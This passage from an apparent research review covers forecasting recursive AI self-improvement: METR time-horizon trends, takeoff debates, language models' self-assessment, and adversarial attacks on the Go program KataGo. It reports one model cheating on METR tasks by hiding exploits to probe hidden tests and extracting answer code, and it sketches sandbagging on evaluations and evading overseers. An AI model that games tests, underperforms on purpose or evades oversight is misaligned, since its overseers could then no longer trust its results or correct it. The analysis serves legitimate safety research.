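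Part of that acceleration depends on which tasks METR uses. With the old suite, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days. The new tasks raised GPT-5's estimated horizon by 55% and lowered that of one version of GPT-4 by 57%, which made the trend steeper although neither model had changed. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the others.

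In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician William Fithian (2026) questioned METR's assumption that difficulty for an AI rises in proportion to the logarithm of human time. He re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without this assumption and found that difficulty barely rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, and rises almost linearly elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Leading models crossed the easy stretch between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so some of the speed of the recent trend may come from the logarithmic scale.

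Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, argues that a 50% success rate is a low bar and has little to do with reliable performance. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the model had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on the older suite, but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. METR replies that the two horizons have grown at very similar rates, and that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, all very short. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the tasks are unrealistic and that the human testers are a small and biased sample. METR concedes much of the point about realism, since its tasks are cleaner than most paid work and models do worse on messier ones.

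### How the measure met its ceiling

To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, a test needs enough tasks that the model fails. By early 2026 METR was running out of such tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the enlarged suite as nearly saturated. In April, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reported an interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, a spread of 3.7 doublings. On 8 May METR added an estimate of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

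When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same harness. In one task the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that gave the expected answer. The model's estimated horizon therefore depended heavily on whether METR counted such runs as successes, failures or neither.

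For Claude Opus 5.5 in September, METR (2026) turned to other kinds of evidence, judging research ability partly from five separate tasks, including a competition to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a related measure. METR calculated how much people and AI agents spend to speed up this training by the same amount, and looked for the budget at which the two cost the same. Below that budget, the AI is cheaper. For six models, the budget ranged from $0 to $3,300, with human work costing roughly $2,500 for each 1% of speed gained.

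*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles about every 3.6 months. Faisal takes these figures from The Information, a technology news site.

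The update also included work that a program cannot easily score, and models did much worse on it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at rating philosophical arguments. The long time horizon therefore reflects only the easily scored part of an uneven capability profile. A self-improving system would have to choose what to research next, which looks more like the work that models did badly.

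### Extending the line

A working month is about 167 hours. Reaching that length takes about 3.4 doublings from 16 hours, or about 2.1 from a 40-hour week. How long those doublings would take depends on which past period's trend one projects forward.

| Doubling time | From 16 hours to a month | From 40 hours to a month |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 300 days | 180 days |
| 3.6 months | 370 days | 230 days |
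| 4 months | 410 days | 250 days |
| 196 days | 660 days | 400 days |

Starting from Mythos Preview in spring 2026, the answers range from early 2027 to early 2028, and all of them assume a straight line. The line's starting point is also uncertain, since the interval for Opus 4.6 alone is wider than the distance from 16 hours to a working month.

Extrapolating the trend can give a poor forecast even when growth stays roughly exponential, because the rate can change. In March 2025, METR's data showed task length doubling every seven months. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 60 minutes, that rate predicts about two and a half hours nine months later, when Opus 4.5 appeared. METR measured more than five hours.

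*AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid self-improvement, forecast that the 80% horizon would grow faster than exponentially and reach four hours by the end of 2025. In August 2025, a commenter on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) took GPT-5's horizon of 25 minutes as strong evidence against that forecast. The year ended with Opus 4.5 at 27 minutes, about a ninth of the forecast. A few months later, Mythos Preview reached three or four hours. The forecast had looked badly wrong in December but now looked only a few months off, although METR had changed its task suite in between.

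A fitted trend assumes that whatever drove past progress will keep growing at the same rate, which *METR Time Horizons* (2026) gives a reason to doubt. It attributes the faster pace since 2024 to a rapid rise in the share of computing power that companies spend on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success at tasks. That share cannot rise forever, so the post forecasts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027 from its current tenfold a year. The November figure, a doubling every 3.6 months, is equivalent to tenfold a year, so it shows no slowdown yet.

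A feedback loop would bend the line the other way. Suppose the first doubling takes T months and each later one takes a fraction r of the time before it. Then n doublings take

T(1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r).

With T = 4 and r = 0.9, going from 16 hours to a working month takes about 12 months instead of the steady trend's 13.5. Noise in the measurements could easily hide that difference. Ten doublings take about 26 months instead of 40. As n grows without limit, the total approaches 40 months, so the model predicts an infinite horizon by the time the steady trend completes its tenth doubling. No real process can do that, so a bottleneck would have to slow it first. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* mentions economic models in which automated research compresses many years of progress into months.

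METR tested for this kind of bend in its first paper. For models released between 2019 and March 2025, an exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola, the kind of curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. That shows no strong loop operated during those years, but it is much weaker evidence about a loop that began afterwards. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR investigated Anthropic in November 2026 and attributed most of a recent acceleration there to AI.

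Even with a correct forecast of the horizon, we might not know when AI will be able to do a month of real research. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the futurist Ramez Naam compares benchmark estimates with records of work inside two companies. He puts the 80% horizon on this work at about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and about 9 minutes for Google. Estimates based on METR's chart are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. The exact ratios mean little because the tasks and the ways of timing them differ, but these differences are unlikely to explain all of such a large gap.

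Naam also argues that the real horizon is growing much more slowly than forecast. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives some support to a more optimistic view. From March to October 2026, its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. These gains are large, but a system that completes nearly half of its two-to-four-hour tasks still needs someone to find and repair the rest, and Naam's 80% figure is more sensitive to those failures.

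### Steady inputs and abrupt outcomes

METR (2025) noted, in a post announcing the first paper, that agents often seem to struggle more with stringing actions together than with any single step. In a simple model where a task has n steps, each step succeeds independently with probability p, and one failure ruins the whole task, the chance of finishing is pⁿ, which can be low for a long task even when p is high.

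| Reliability per step | Chance of finishing 50 steps | Number of steps with a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | 7 |
| 95% | 8% | 14 |
| 99% | 60% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 95% | 693 |

When the reliability of each step rises from 90% to 99%, the chance of finishing the whole task rises more than a hundredfold. A developer who tried the task 100 times at 90% reliability would most likely see no successes and might conclude that the ability was absent. A developer who recorded errors per step could have anticipated the jump.

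The model may also explain why the time horizon rises so evenly. Halving the error rate per step roughly doubles the number of steps that a system has a 50% chance of completing. If the error rate falls by a constant percentage each month, task length therefore grows exponentially. If the error rate halves every four months, the success rate per step takes about 13 months to rise from 90% to 99%.

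Real agents do not fit the model closely. If steps were independent, the 50% horizon would be about three times the 80% horizon, but for Opus 4.5 it was nearly eleven times as long. Agents can also notice and repair mistakes, which the model rules out. GPT-5 always solved some tasks and always failed others of similar length, which suggests that success depends heavily on the kind of task. If so, more reliable steps would let agents do some kinds of work well before others.

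Chess offers a real case. Andy Jones of Anthropic points out that chess engines have gained about 50 Elo points a year for four decades. In 2000 a grandmaster could expect to win 90% of games against a computer, and ten years later could expect to lose 90%. The percentages are probably a little too dramatic for the rate. In the Elo system, a player who leads by d points has an expected score, counting a draw as half a win, of

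E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

A grandmaster who scores 90% against an engine leads it by about 382 rating points. For that score to fall to 10%, the engine must gain about 763 points on the grandmaster, which takes 15 years at 50 points a year. Ten years at that rate would take a grandmaster's score from 81% to 19%. Either way, the advantage passed from grandmasters to engines within part of one playing career, while the engines improved at their usual pace.

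Because grandmasters' ratings are public, anyone could have estimated when chess engines would overtake them by extrapolating the trend in the engines' ratings. Someone who counted only wins in top matches would have seen people go from nearly always winning to nearly always losing. In AI research, the time horizon is a rough equivalent of an engine's rating, but there is no known equivalent of the grandmaster's rating to compare it with, because no one has established how long a time horizon or how much reliability a system needs to run a round of improvement without people.

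### Can developers predict new abilities?

Researchers argued over the same problem when language models seemed to gain abilities suddenly as they grew. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. In arithmetic, for instance, models scored close to zero over a wide range of sizes and then improved sharply.

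Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps came from the scoring. If a sum counts as correct only when every digit is right, the score behaves like pⁿ, where n is the number of digits instead of steps. When they gave partial credit for nearly right answers, performance on arithmetic improved smoothly. They also found that more than 92% of the apparent emergent abilities in one large collection of tests appeared under two strict scoring rules.

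For someone who wants to know when an AI can complete a training run without help, the all-or-nothing score is the one that matters, because a program that is 98% correct may not run. Partial-credit scores help forecasters by giving advance notice of when an AI will succeed on the all-or-nothing measure.

Later work tried to predict the abilities of larger models from smaller ones, with partial success. In its technical report on GPT-4 (2023), OpenAI said that it had predicted the model's success on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell and colleagues gave small models extra training on a task, which made the ability appear earlier, and used the results to estimate when it would appear without that training. In some cases they could predict this for models trained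 with up to four times as much computing power. Schaeffer and colleagues found in 2024 that multiple-choice scores remain hard to predict, partly because they depend on the probability a model gives to each wrong answer as well as to the right one.

These methods extend a curve from smaller models to larger ones of the same general kind. A loop in which AI systems redesign the training method could produce a model of a different kind, and the forecast would then rest on models that don't resemble it.

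### The dispute over sudden takeoff

The argument over how fast AI self-improvement would go is older than language models. In a 2008 exchange of blog posts, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who studies the risks of advanced AI, argued that one project could go from modest to overwhelming abilities very quickly. He reasoned that human culture and science have advanced enormously while the brain that produces them has stayed much the same. An AI that could redesign its own mind would remove this limit, and each improvement would help it find more.

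The economist Robin Hanson thought a single project was unlikely to outrun the rest of the world. In his view, ability comes mostly from many separate pieces of knowledge, and innovators build on and trade with one another. So a small group that discovered a better design would still lack most of what the wider economy knows. Hanson accepted that machine intelligence could make the whole economy grow far faster, but he doubted that the growth would stay inside one laboratory.

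Yudkowsky discussed the subject again in 2021 with Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who expects progress to be fast but continuous. Christiano argues that before anyone builds an AI that is excellent at improving AI, someone will build one that is mediocre at it. Companies will already be using the mediocre one and competing to improve it, so a sudden breakthrough will add less. His "slow" takeoff is still very fast by ordinary standards. He defines it as one in which the world economy doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

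Yudkowsky replied that a technology can matter little until it crosses a threshold. Human brains differ from those of chimpanzees mainly in size and some details of organisation, yet only humans built an industrial civilisation. Christiano answered that evolution was not trying to produce technology, whereas companies are trying to build useful AI and will invest in any partial version that works.

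Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for a prediction they disagreed on and settled on whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano gave it a probability of about 8% and Yudkowsky at least 16%. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores. Given those probabilities, the result favours Yudkowsky's view by a factor of about two. This is weak evidence about takeoff, since a model can be exceptional at mathematics and ordinary elsewhere.

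In 2025, progress on software tasks looked more like Christiano's picture. Greenblatt had thought that expanded reinforcement learning and much larger training runs might raise horizons to eight hours by August. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025), he instead found progress perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, without any very large jump. But Yudkowsky's claim is about systems that can do most of the research themselves, which the models of 2025 could not do.

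#### Would self-knowledge cause a jump?

In *Examining intuitions around discontinuity driven by recursive self improvement (RSI)*, Jacob Pfau argues against an idea he once found plausible, that an AI that understands its own workings could improve itself in a way no earlier system could. Even an AI with a rich set of tools for editing itself would have to search an enormous space of possible changes and work out which of them caused an improvement, and ordinary training faces the same two problems. People have some insight into their own thoughts, but it would not tell them which neurons to change even if they had the instruments to do it.

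Pfau expects such access to improve the coefficient of a scaling law, the formula that relates a model's errors to the computing power used in training. A typical form is L = A × C^(−α), where L is the error, C is the computing power, and A and α are constants. Lowering A makes every model somewhat better without making the curve steeper. The gain need not be small, since if α is 0.05, lowering A by 5% reduces error as much as using about 2.8 times the computing power. However, this is a one-time gain unless the AI can keep finding similar improvements.

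He makes a similar case about choosing what to learn. A well-calibrated AI could save some effort by skipping questions it already answers correctly and practising on harder ones. To gain much more, it would have to find or invent problems that develop exactly the ability it lacks, and there are far too many possible problems to search through. Long-term planning is especially hard to practise because plans take a long time to produce results and chances to practise it are rare.

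These arguments are plausible, but nobody has measured how much self-knowledge speeds up learning. The comparison with human introspection may also understate what an AI could do, because an AI can experiment on exact copies of itself. Pfau also leaves out what he calls a possibly better case for fast takeoff, in which automated researchers make progress faster than exponentially. In the formula for shrinking doubling times, growth becomes faster than exponential even if each doubling takes only 10% less time than the one before, so no single doubling needs a breakthrough.

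### What smooth progress offers

If abilities rise in small steps, a developer can get some warning. The gap between METR's 50% and 80% horizons gives a rough idea of how much. The gap was about 3.4 doublings for Opus 4.5 and a little over two for Mythos Preview. If the curve keeps its shape and horizons double every four months, the success rate on tasks of a given length takes 8 to 14 months to rise from 50% to 80%. During that period, people would see the AI succeed often enough to take it seriously, though its failures would mean it still needed help.

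When steps are small, developers also learn more about the next system from testing the current one, because the two will probably share most of their faults. If a round of improvement introduces something harmful, the new system will be only a little more capable than one they have already handled.

However, a smooth trend can still be very steep, which leaves little time for correction. If horizons doubled every 89 days, then by the end of a year-long safety study, the systems in use would have horizons about 17 times as long as those of the systems studied. If each round of self-improvement took less time than the last, the time for correction would shrink further without any visible break in the trend.

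Outsiders may also see larger steps than the developer does. The blogger thezvi observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's public models alone could suggest one step up at Mythos on an otherwise unchanged trend, while including its internal models shows continuing acceleration. Only people who have the measurements get the warning, and METR's measure became unreliable as time horizons approached the length of real research projects.

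A model's behavior can also change abruptly while its abilities improve steadily. A model that cannot reach a test's hidden files may exploit them as soon as it can. Developers who extrapolate the trend in task length will not learn from it whether the next system will do the task or cheat.

Smooth progress can make recursive self-improvement more likely while making each round less dangerous. A company can more easily justify another round when it expects a modest, predictable gain and the last round did no obvious harm. But many such rounds can together take a system beyond people's ability to supervise it, without any single round giving the company a clear reason to stop.

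## Whether language models can predict their own successes and failures

People can use trend lines to forecast an AI system's abilities, and the system can also forecast its own performance. In the earlier numerical example, an AI built a successor only because it overestimated its skill at alignment. Current language models make a similar mistake on ordinary programming tasks, where they predict success far more often than they achieve it.

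Early results looked better. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) found that larger models gave well-calibrated probabilities on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions when the questions were in the right format. They also trained models to estimate the probability that they knew the answer to a question, without reference to any particular answer. The models did this well, and the skill partly carried over to new kinds of task, but their estimates were less well calibrated on those tasks. A system that keeps changing itself would often face new kinds of task too, and it would have to judge multi-step work rather than single answers.

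### Calibration and discrimination

A model's forecasts of its own success can be accurate on average without showing which tasks it will fail. Suppose a model assigns a 60% chance of success to each of 100 tasks and completes 60 of them. Its forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but they don't distinguish the tasks it will complete from the 40 it will fail. Suppose another model assigns 95% to the 60 tasks it will complete and 85% to the 40 it will fail. It is badly overconfident, but anyone who knows this pattern can send the 85% tasks to a person.

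What the overconfident model has is discrimination, the ability to tell likely successes from likely failures. Researchers usually measure it with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Pick at random one task that the model completed and one that it failed. Then

AUROC = P(higher forecast for the completed task) + ½ × P(equal forecasts).

Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. A common measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, forecasts are grouped by confidence, and the gaps between average confidence and actual success rate in each group are averaged, with larger groups given more weight.

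| Model | Average forecast | Actual success | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says 60% every time | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.5 |
| Says 95% or 85% | 91% | 60% | 0.37 | 1 |

Overconfidence is easier to correct than an inability to distinguish tasks the model will complete from tasks it will fail. With a record of past results, a developer can fit a curve that converts the model's stated confidence into a realistic estimate of its chance of success. But the curve can't separate the two kinds of task if the model gives the same forecast for both.

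A high AUROC can also overstate how well a model predicts its own failures. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) warns that a score pooled over many tasks reflects differences in task difficulty as well as the agent's ability to predict failure. An agent that forecasts a low chance of success on tasks that look hard will score well, even if it cannot tell which of its attempts at the same task will fail. A system choosing between several versions of a change to its own code would need to tell such attempts apart.

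### Forecasts before and during a task

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, tested models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families. They asked each model for its chance of solving each of 1,140 short Python problems in a single attempt, and separately had it attempt them. They turned off hidden reasoning for this experiment because a reasoning model could otherwise have solved the problem before giving its forecast.

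Every model overestimated its success rate, though most were better than chance at distinguishing tasks they would succeed at from tasks they would fail. Forecasts did not tend to improve in newer and larger Llama and GPT models. More capable Claude models were steadily less overconfident and seemed better at distinguishing the two kinds of task, but most Claude models were still worse at this than several Llama and GPT models.

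Barkan and colleagues then made failure costly. They offered each model nine programming contracts in a row, paying $1 for a correct solution and charging $1 for a wrong one. The model could decline a contract, and it could see how its earlier ones had turned out. If p is the chance of success, accepting is worth

p × 1 − (1 − p) × 1 = 2p − 1 dollars on average,

so a model that cares only about average profit should accept when p is above one half. The researchers chose the contracts so that the model could solve half of them. Accepting everything therefore earned nothing on average, while perfect foresight would have earned 50 cents per contract.

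Over 512 such sequences, Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to decline some contracts and was accepting about half by the fifth. Its profit rose, although it got no better at telling which tasks it would succeed at. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more with experience, but GPT-4.1 barely changed its behaviour and earned roughly nothing. Even after seeing itself fail half the time, every model estimated its average chance of success at above 50%.

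The models' choices mostly followed from their forecasts. Each model accepted contracts when its confidence was above some level and declined them otherwise, and all were risk-averse. Their poor decisions came mainly from inflated forecasts, so a model with more accurate forecasts could make better decisions without learning anything new about how to decide.

Barkan and colleagues tested forecasting on longer tasks by giving ten OpenAI and Claude models 499 real software issues from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. Each model could use its tools up to 70 times per issue and re-estimated its chance of success after every use. All the Sonnet models grew more overconfident on average as they worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model tested, became much less overconfident. The researchers had expected the forecasts to improve as the models got to know the task. The Sonnet models quickly gained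 confidence on issues they went on to fix, but then slowly gained it on the others too, which wiped out their early improvement in telling the two groups apart. Reasoning models did no better than the rest.

### Agents that judge their own code

Barkan and colleagues give most of their results for individual models only as charts. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) gives numbers for newer models on harder work. It used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where a typical solution changes about 107 lines across four files. One copy of a model wrote the code, and another estimated the chance that it would work. The second copy made its estimate before the work began, after seeing the finished code, or after seeing the code and being told to look for bugs.

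| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Forecast before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Forecast after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Forecast after searching for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after searching for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

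Seeing the finished code did not help the models tell good solutions from bad ones, and it may have hurt. On a task about a web browser's dark mode, one copy of a model gave a 45% chance of success beforehand because it was unsure of a technical name. Another copy gave 82% after seeing plausible-looking code, but the code failed. With only 100 tasks, the differences in AUROC for individual models could be chance, though all three models did slightly worse after seeing the code.

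Claude's forecasts during the work show that calibration can improve while discrimination, the ability to tell successes from failures, gets worse. Between a quarter and half of the way through, its calibration error fell from 0.31 to 0.19, but its AUROC also fell, from 0.62 to 0.52, which is close to guessing. Claude had become less confident about every task, including those it went on to complete, so the lower calibration error was not a sign of growing self-knowledge.

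Telling GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini and Claude to search for bugs made all three less overconfident. But GPT-5.2-Codex's confidence fell equally for working and faulty code, so the instruction didn't help it distinguish between them. Rescaling its ordinary forecasts reduced its calibration error to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug search. Gemini's and Claude's confidence fell more for faulty code than for working code, which suggests that they found some real problems.

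Checking one company's model with another's may offer less protection than it seems to. In 87% of cases, the three models agreed before the work began on whether the code would pass, and only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also found GPT-5.1 overconfident on all five benchmarks it tested, with calibration errors from 0.24 to 0.66. More elaborate reporting of uncertainty slightly lowered average success across five models, from 28.6% to 27.0%. None of these experiments included newer models such as GPT-6 Astra, so the size of the problem may have changed.

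### Do the forecasts come from looking inward?

A model might predict whether it will succeed at a task from its own internal state or from general clues, such as how hard the problem looks. General clues stay the same when the model changes, so a model that relied on them would misjudge its abilities just after modifying itself.

There is only weak evidence that language models know their own abilities. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) found that models' overall confidence corresponds poorly to their overall performance, and that a model that is more confident than others on one benchmark tends to be more confident on the rest. Their confidence seems to reflect a general tendency to sound more or less sure, rather than knowledge of their own ability. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) found essentially no relation between stated confidence and accuracy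 before fine-tuning, but fine-tuning improved that relation substantially in all ten models tested. The paper cautions that a model may learn statistical shortcuts, which can fail when conditions change.

Other experiments test introspection directly. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, added a pattern representing a concept, such as "all caps", to a model's internal activity and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes said immediately that it did and named the concept correctly. Anthropic put its success rate at about 20% with the best settings. Such tests need trials without an injection, because a model that always answered yes would otherwise appear to detect every injection.

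Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that this is introspection. They found that models could not reliably distinguish tampering with their internal states from tampering with the text they were reading, so the models may notice only that something is odd. In another test, models had to predict labels derived from their own hidden states, and simple classifiers that saw only the input did equally well. By contrast, *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) held the visible text fixed while changing the hidden states, and identified model components that influence whether the model reports a change. The reports can therefore depend on internal events, but researchers still dispute whether the model recognises them as internal.

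Models may also have some private knowledge of how they will behave. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Binder and colleagues, who trained a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations. The model did this more accurately than a second model trained on records of the first one's behaviour. But in another study the survey covers, models' judgements about whether sentences were grammatical matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities. Even if a model reliably succeeded on either kind of test, it would still be far from knowing which of its own changes to a training program contain a mistake.

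### A proposed threshold for self-improvement

*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) makes a much stronger claim for self-knowledge, proposing that an AI cannot keep improving itself without human intervention until it crosses an "introspection threshold". The idea comes from the mathematician John von Neumann, who in the late 1940s asked how a machine could build another at least as complex as itself. He thought that below some critical size each generation would be simpler than the last, and that above it complexity could grow. His solution was a machine that carries a blueprint of itself, builds a new machine from it and gives the new machine a copy.

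The software equivalent is a quine, a program that prints its own source code. A result in computability theory, Kleene's second recursion theorem, guarantees that such programs exist. For any procedure f that always finishes and turns one program into another, there is a program e such that

φₑ ≃ φ_f(e).

Here φₑ is the function that program e computes, and ≃ means that both sides give the same outputs. In effect, e behaves as if f had already been applied to its own code. Zhang and colleagues choose an f that simulates a program for at most T steps, so e simulates itself, and this is their formal meaning of introspection. To get self-improvement, they chain three operations together:

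f = M ∘ V ∘ f_T.

From right to left, f_T runs the program for up to T steps, V evaluates the run, and M rewrites the code. The rewritten program is the successor, which repeats the process.

Zhang and colleagues offer proofs that, in this formal model, a program can reach any other program through a finite series of changes, and that a self-contained program that can deliberately rewrite every part of itself must carry a full description of itself and a way to read it. They also show that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary change is an improvement, so they judge only the first T steps. The threshold remains a conjecture, and they acknowledge that meeting its conditions would not guarantee rising performance.

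We can learn little from the proofs about whether a system gets better. One step in the appendix uses a program that accepts every change and counts through all possible strings. It meets the definition of an introspective self-improver, but it doesn't favor better versions over worse ones. There are about 10³⁰ strings of 100 bits, so such a program could take impractically long to find even a small improvement. Introspection in the proofs means access to one's own code, whereas the forecasting experiments test knowledge of one's own failures, which a quine lacks despite having perfect access to its code.

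The requirement also applies only to self-contained programs that can rewrite all of themselves. In a company, the training code is in a repository, the weights are on a disk, and the results are judged using people and tests outside the model. An AI agent with the right permissions could run a copy of itself on test tasks, record the failures and train the next version without examining its own internal activity. Zhang and colleagues accept that a self-description need not be a literal copy of every weight, and they count an agent's code and its model together as one system. On that reading, a system might cross the threshold by gaining new permissions and tools, even if it knew no more about itself.

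As evidence, Zhang and colleagues point out that models that revise their own answers usually stop improving after a few rounds, and often get worse without outside feedback. This fits the conjecture, but it also fits the simpler explanation that the models lack information about which answers are right. Zhang and colleagues do not present their review as a test of the conjecture, and none of the experiments in it varies how well a system knows itself and then measures how long its improvement lasts. One could test this by giving one copy of an agent an accurate record of its past failures and another copy a misleading record, then comparing their progress over many rounds.

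One of their conclusions is useful even if no threshold exists. A program that can rewrite all of its code can also rewrite any safety rule in it. They therefore argue that people must enforce such rules from outside the code that the system can edit, and keep a veto over changes.

### How self-assessment strengthens the loop

A system that knows where it fails can avoid changes it would get wrong and tell its overseers which work to check. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, trained models to recognise questions they could not solve, then used this ability to decide which questions to send from a local model to one in the cloud and to select training data. *Search2Skill* (2026) found that four Qwen3 models began an outside search 27 to 36 percentage points more often on questions they would get wrong, and it suggests that aiming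 searches at these weaknesses could make self-improvement far more efficient. A weakness that a system reports to its overseers is also something it can train on next.

If the system repairs its weaknesses one after another, its capability profile becomes less jagged and it needs people less often to fill the gaps. Better self-assessment can therefore make a self-improvement loop more likely to run with little human help. It can also reduce the chance of accidental damage in each round.

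Poor self-assessment slows the self-improvement loop because the system spends effort on changes that fail, and it also leads the system to keep faulty changes. In the experiment by Kaddour and colleagues, about 28 of every 100 solutions worked across the three models. Under ordinary review, the models still gave 72% of the faulty solutions at least a 70% chance of success. If a self-modifying system kept every change rated that highly, then out of 100 such changes it would keep about 52 faulty ones and at most 28 good ones. After a search for bugs, it would still keep about 32 faulty ones. Outside tests would catch some of these, but the system could not rely on its own confidence to filter them out.

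If a system has harmful goals, its ignorance of its own abilities protects people. Barkan and colleagues give the example of sandbagging, where an AI deliberately scores below its real ability on a test. Suppose it wants to score 50 out of 100 and thinks it can solve 90 problems, but can solve only 60 of those. It picks 50 of the 90 at random to attempt properly and spoils the rest, so it scores about 33. Evaluators may notice a score so far below its target. An AI with accurate forecasts would hit its target and could also judge better which attempts to evade its overseers would succeed.

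Self-improvement also makes self-assessment harder, because each round changes the abilities the system has to estimate. Yang and colleagues faced a small version of this problem, since training a model to assess itself can alter the abilities it is assessing. They therefore compared each trained model's forecasts with its performance after training, not before. Most of a system's earlier self-assessment should still hold after a small change, but after a large one the system may be confidently wrong about a skill that the change damaged.

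Developers would need to test a model's forecasts of its own success separately from its performance after every round of self-improvement. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) found that a high pass rate can hide poor self-awareness, for instance when a model answers correctly but calls tools it did not need. Developers' tests can expose a blind spot only if they include the situations in which the system fails.

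## Superhuman Go programs with weaknesses that self-play did not remove

The strongest programs for the board game Go learn by self-play, which means they play games against themselves and train on the results. One well-studied program trained this way for years and became far stronger than any person, but it kept a weakness that a beginner could point out. Self-play is a narrow working example of recursive self-improvement, though people designed the training method and the program cannot change it.

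In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points, each trying to control more of the board. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to it are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty.

### How self-play works

KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program when researchers attacked it in 2022. Its neural network has two main outputs. The policy output gives a probability for each possible next move, and the value output estimates the chance of winning from the current position. Before each move, the program searches possible continuations, using both outputs to decide which to explore. After the game, training adjusts the policy output to match the search results and the value output to match who won. The improved network then guides a better search, which produces better training examples for the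 next round. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, points out that such a program can start with no knowledge of strategy, and that its examples naturally progress from easy to hard.

Self-play could plausibly remove weaknesses on its own, because any mistake by one side gives the other a chance to win. In theory, idealised versions of self-play converge to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Real programs could instead cycle through strategies that each lose to another, as in rock-paper-scissors, but earlier research had argued that such cycles become rarer in games like Go as players get stronger.

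### The attack on KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. When the adversary searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could query that network on any position but could not see its weights. The adversary began with random play against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it started winning.

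The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, and its training used 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo's. The researchers blocked this attack with a hand-written rule and trained a new adversary, which exploited a different weakness. The new attack also worked with the rule switched off. A "visit" in the table is roughly one position that KataGo examines before moving, and Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is superhuman above about 128 visits.

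| KataGo's search per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

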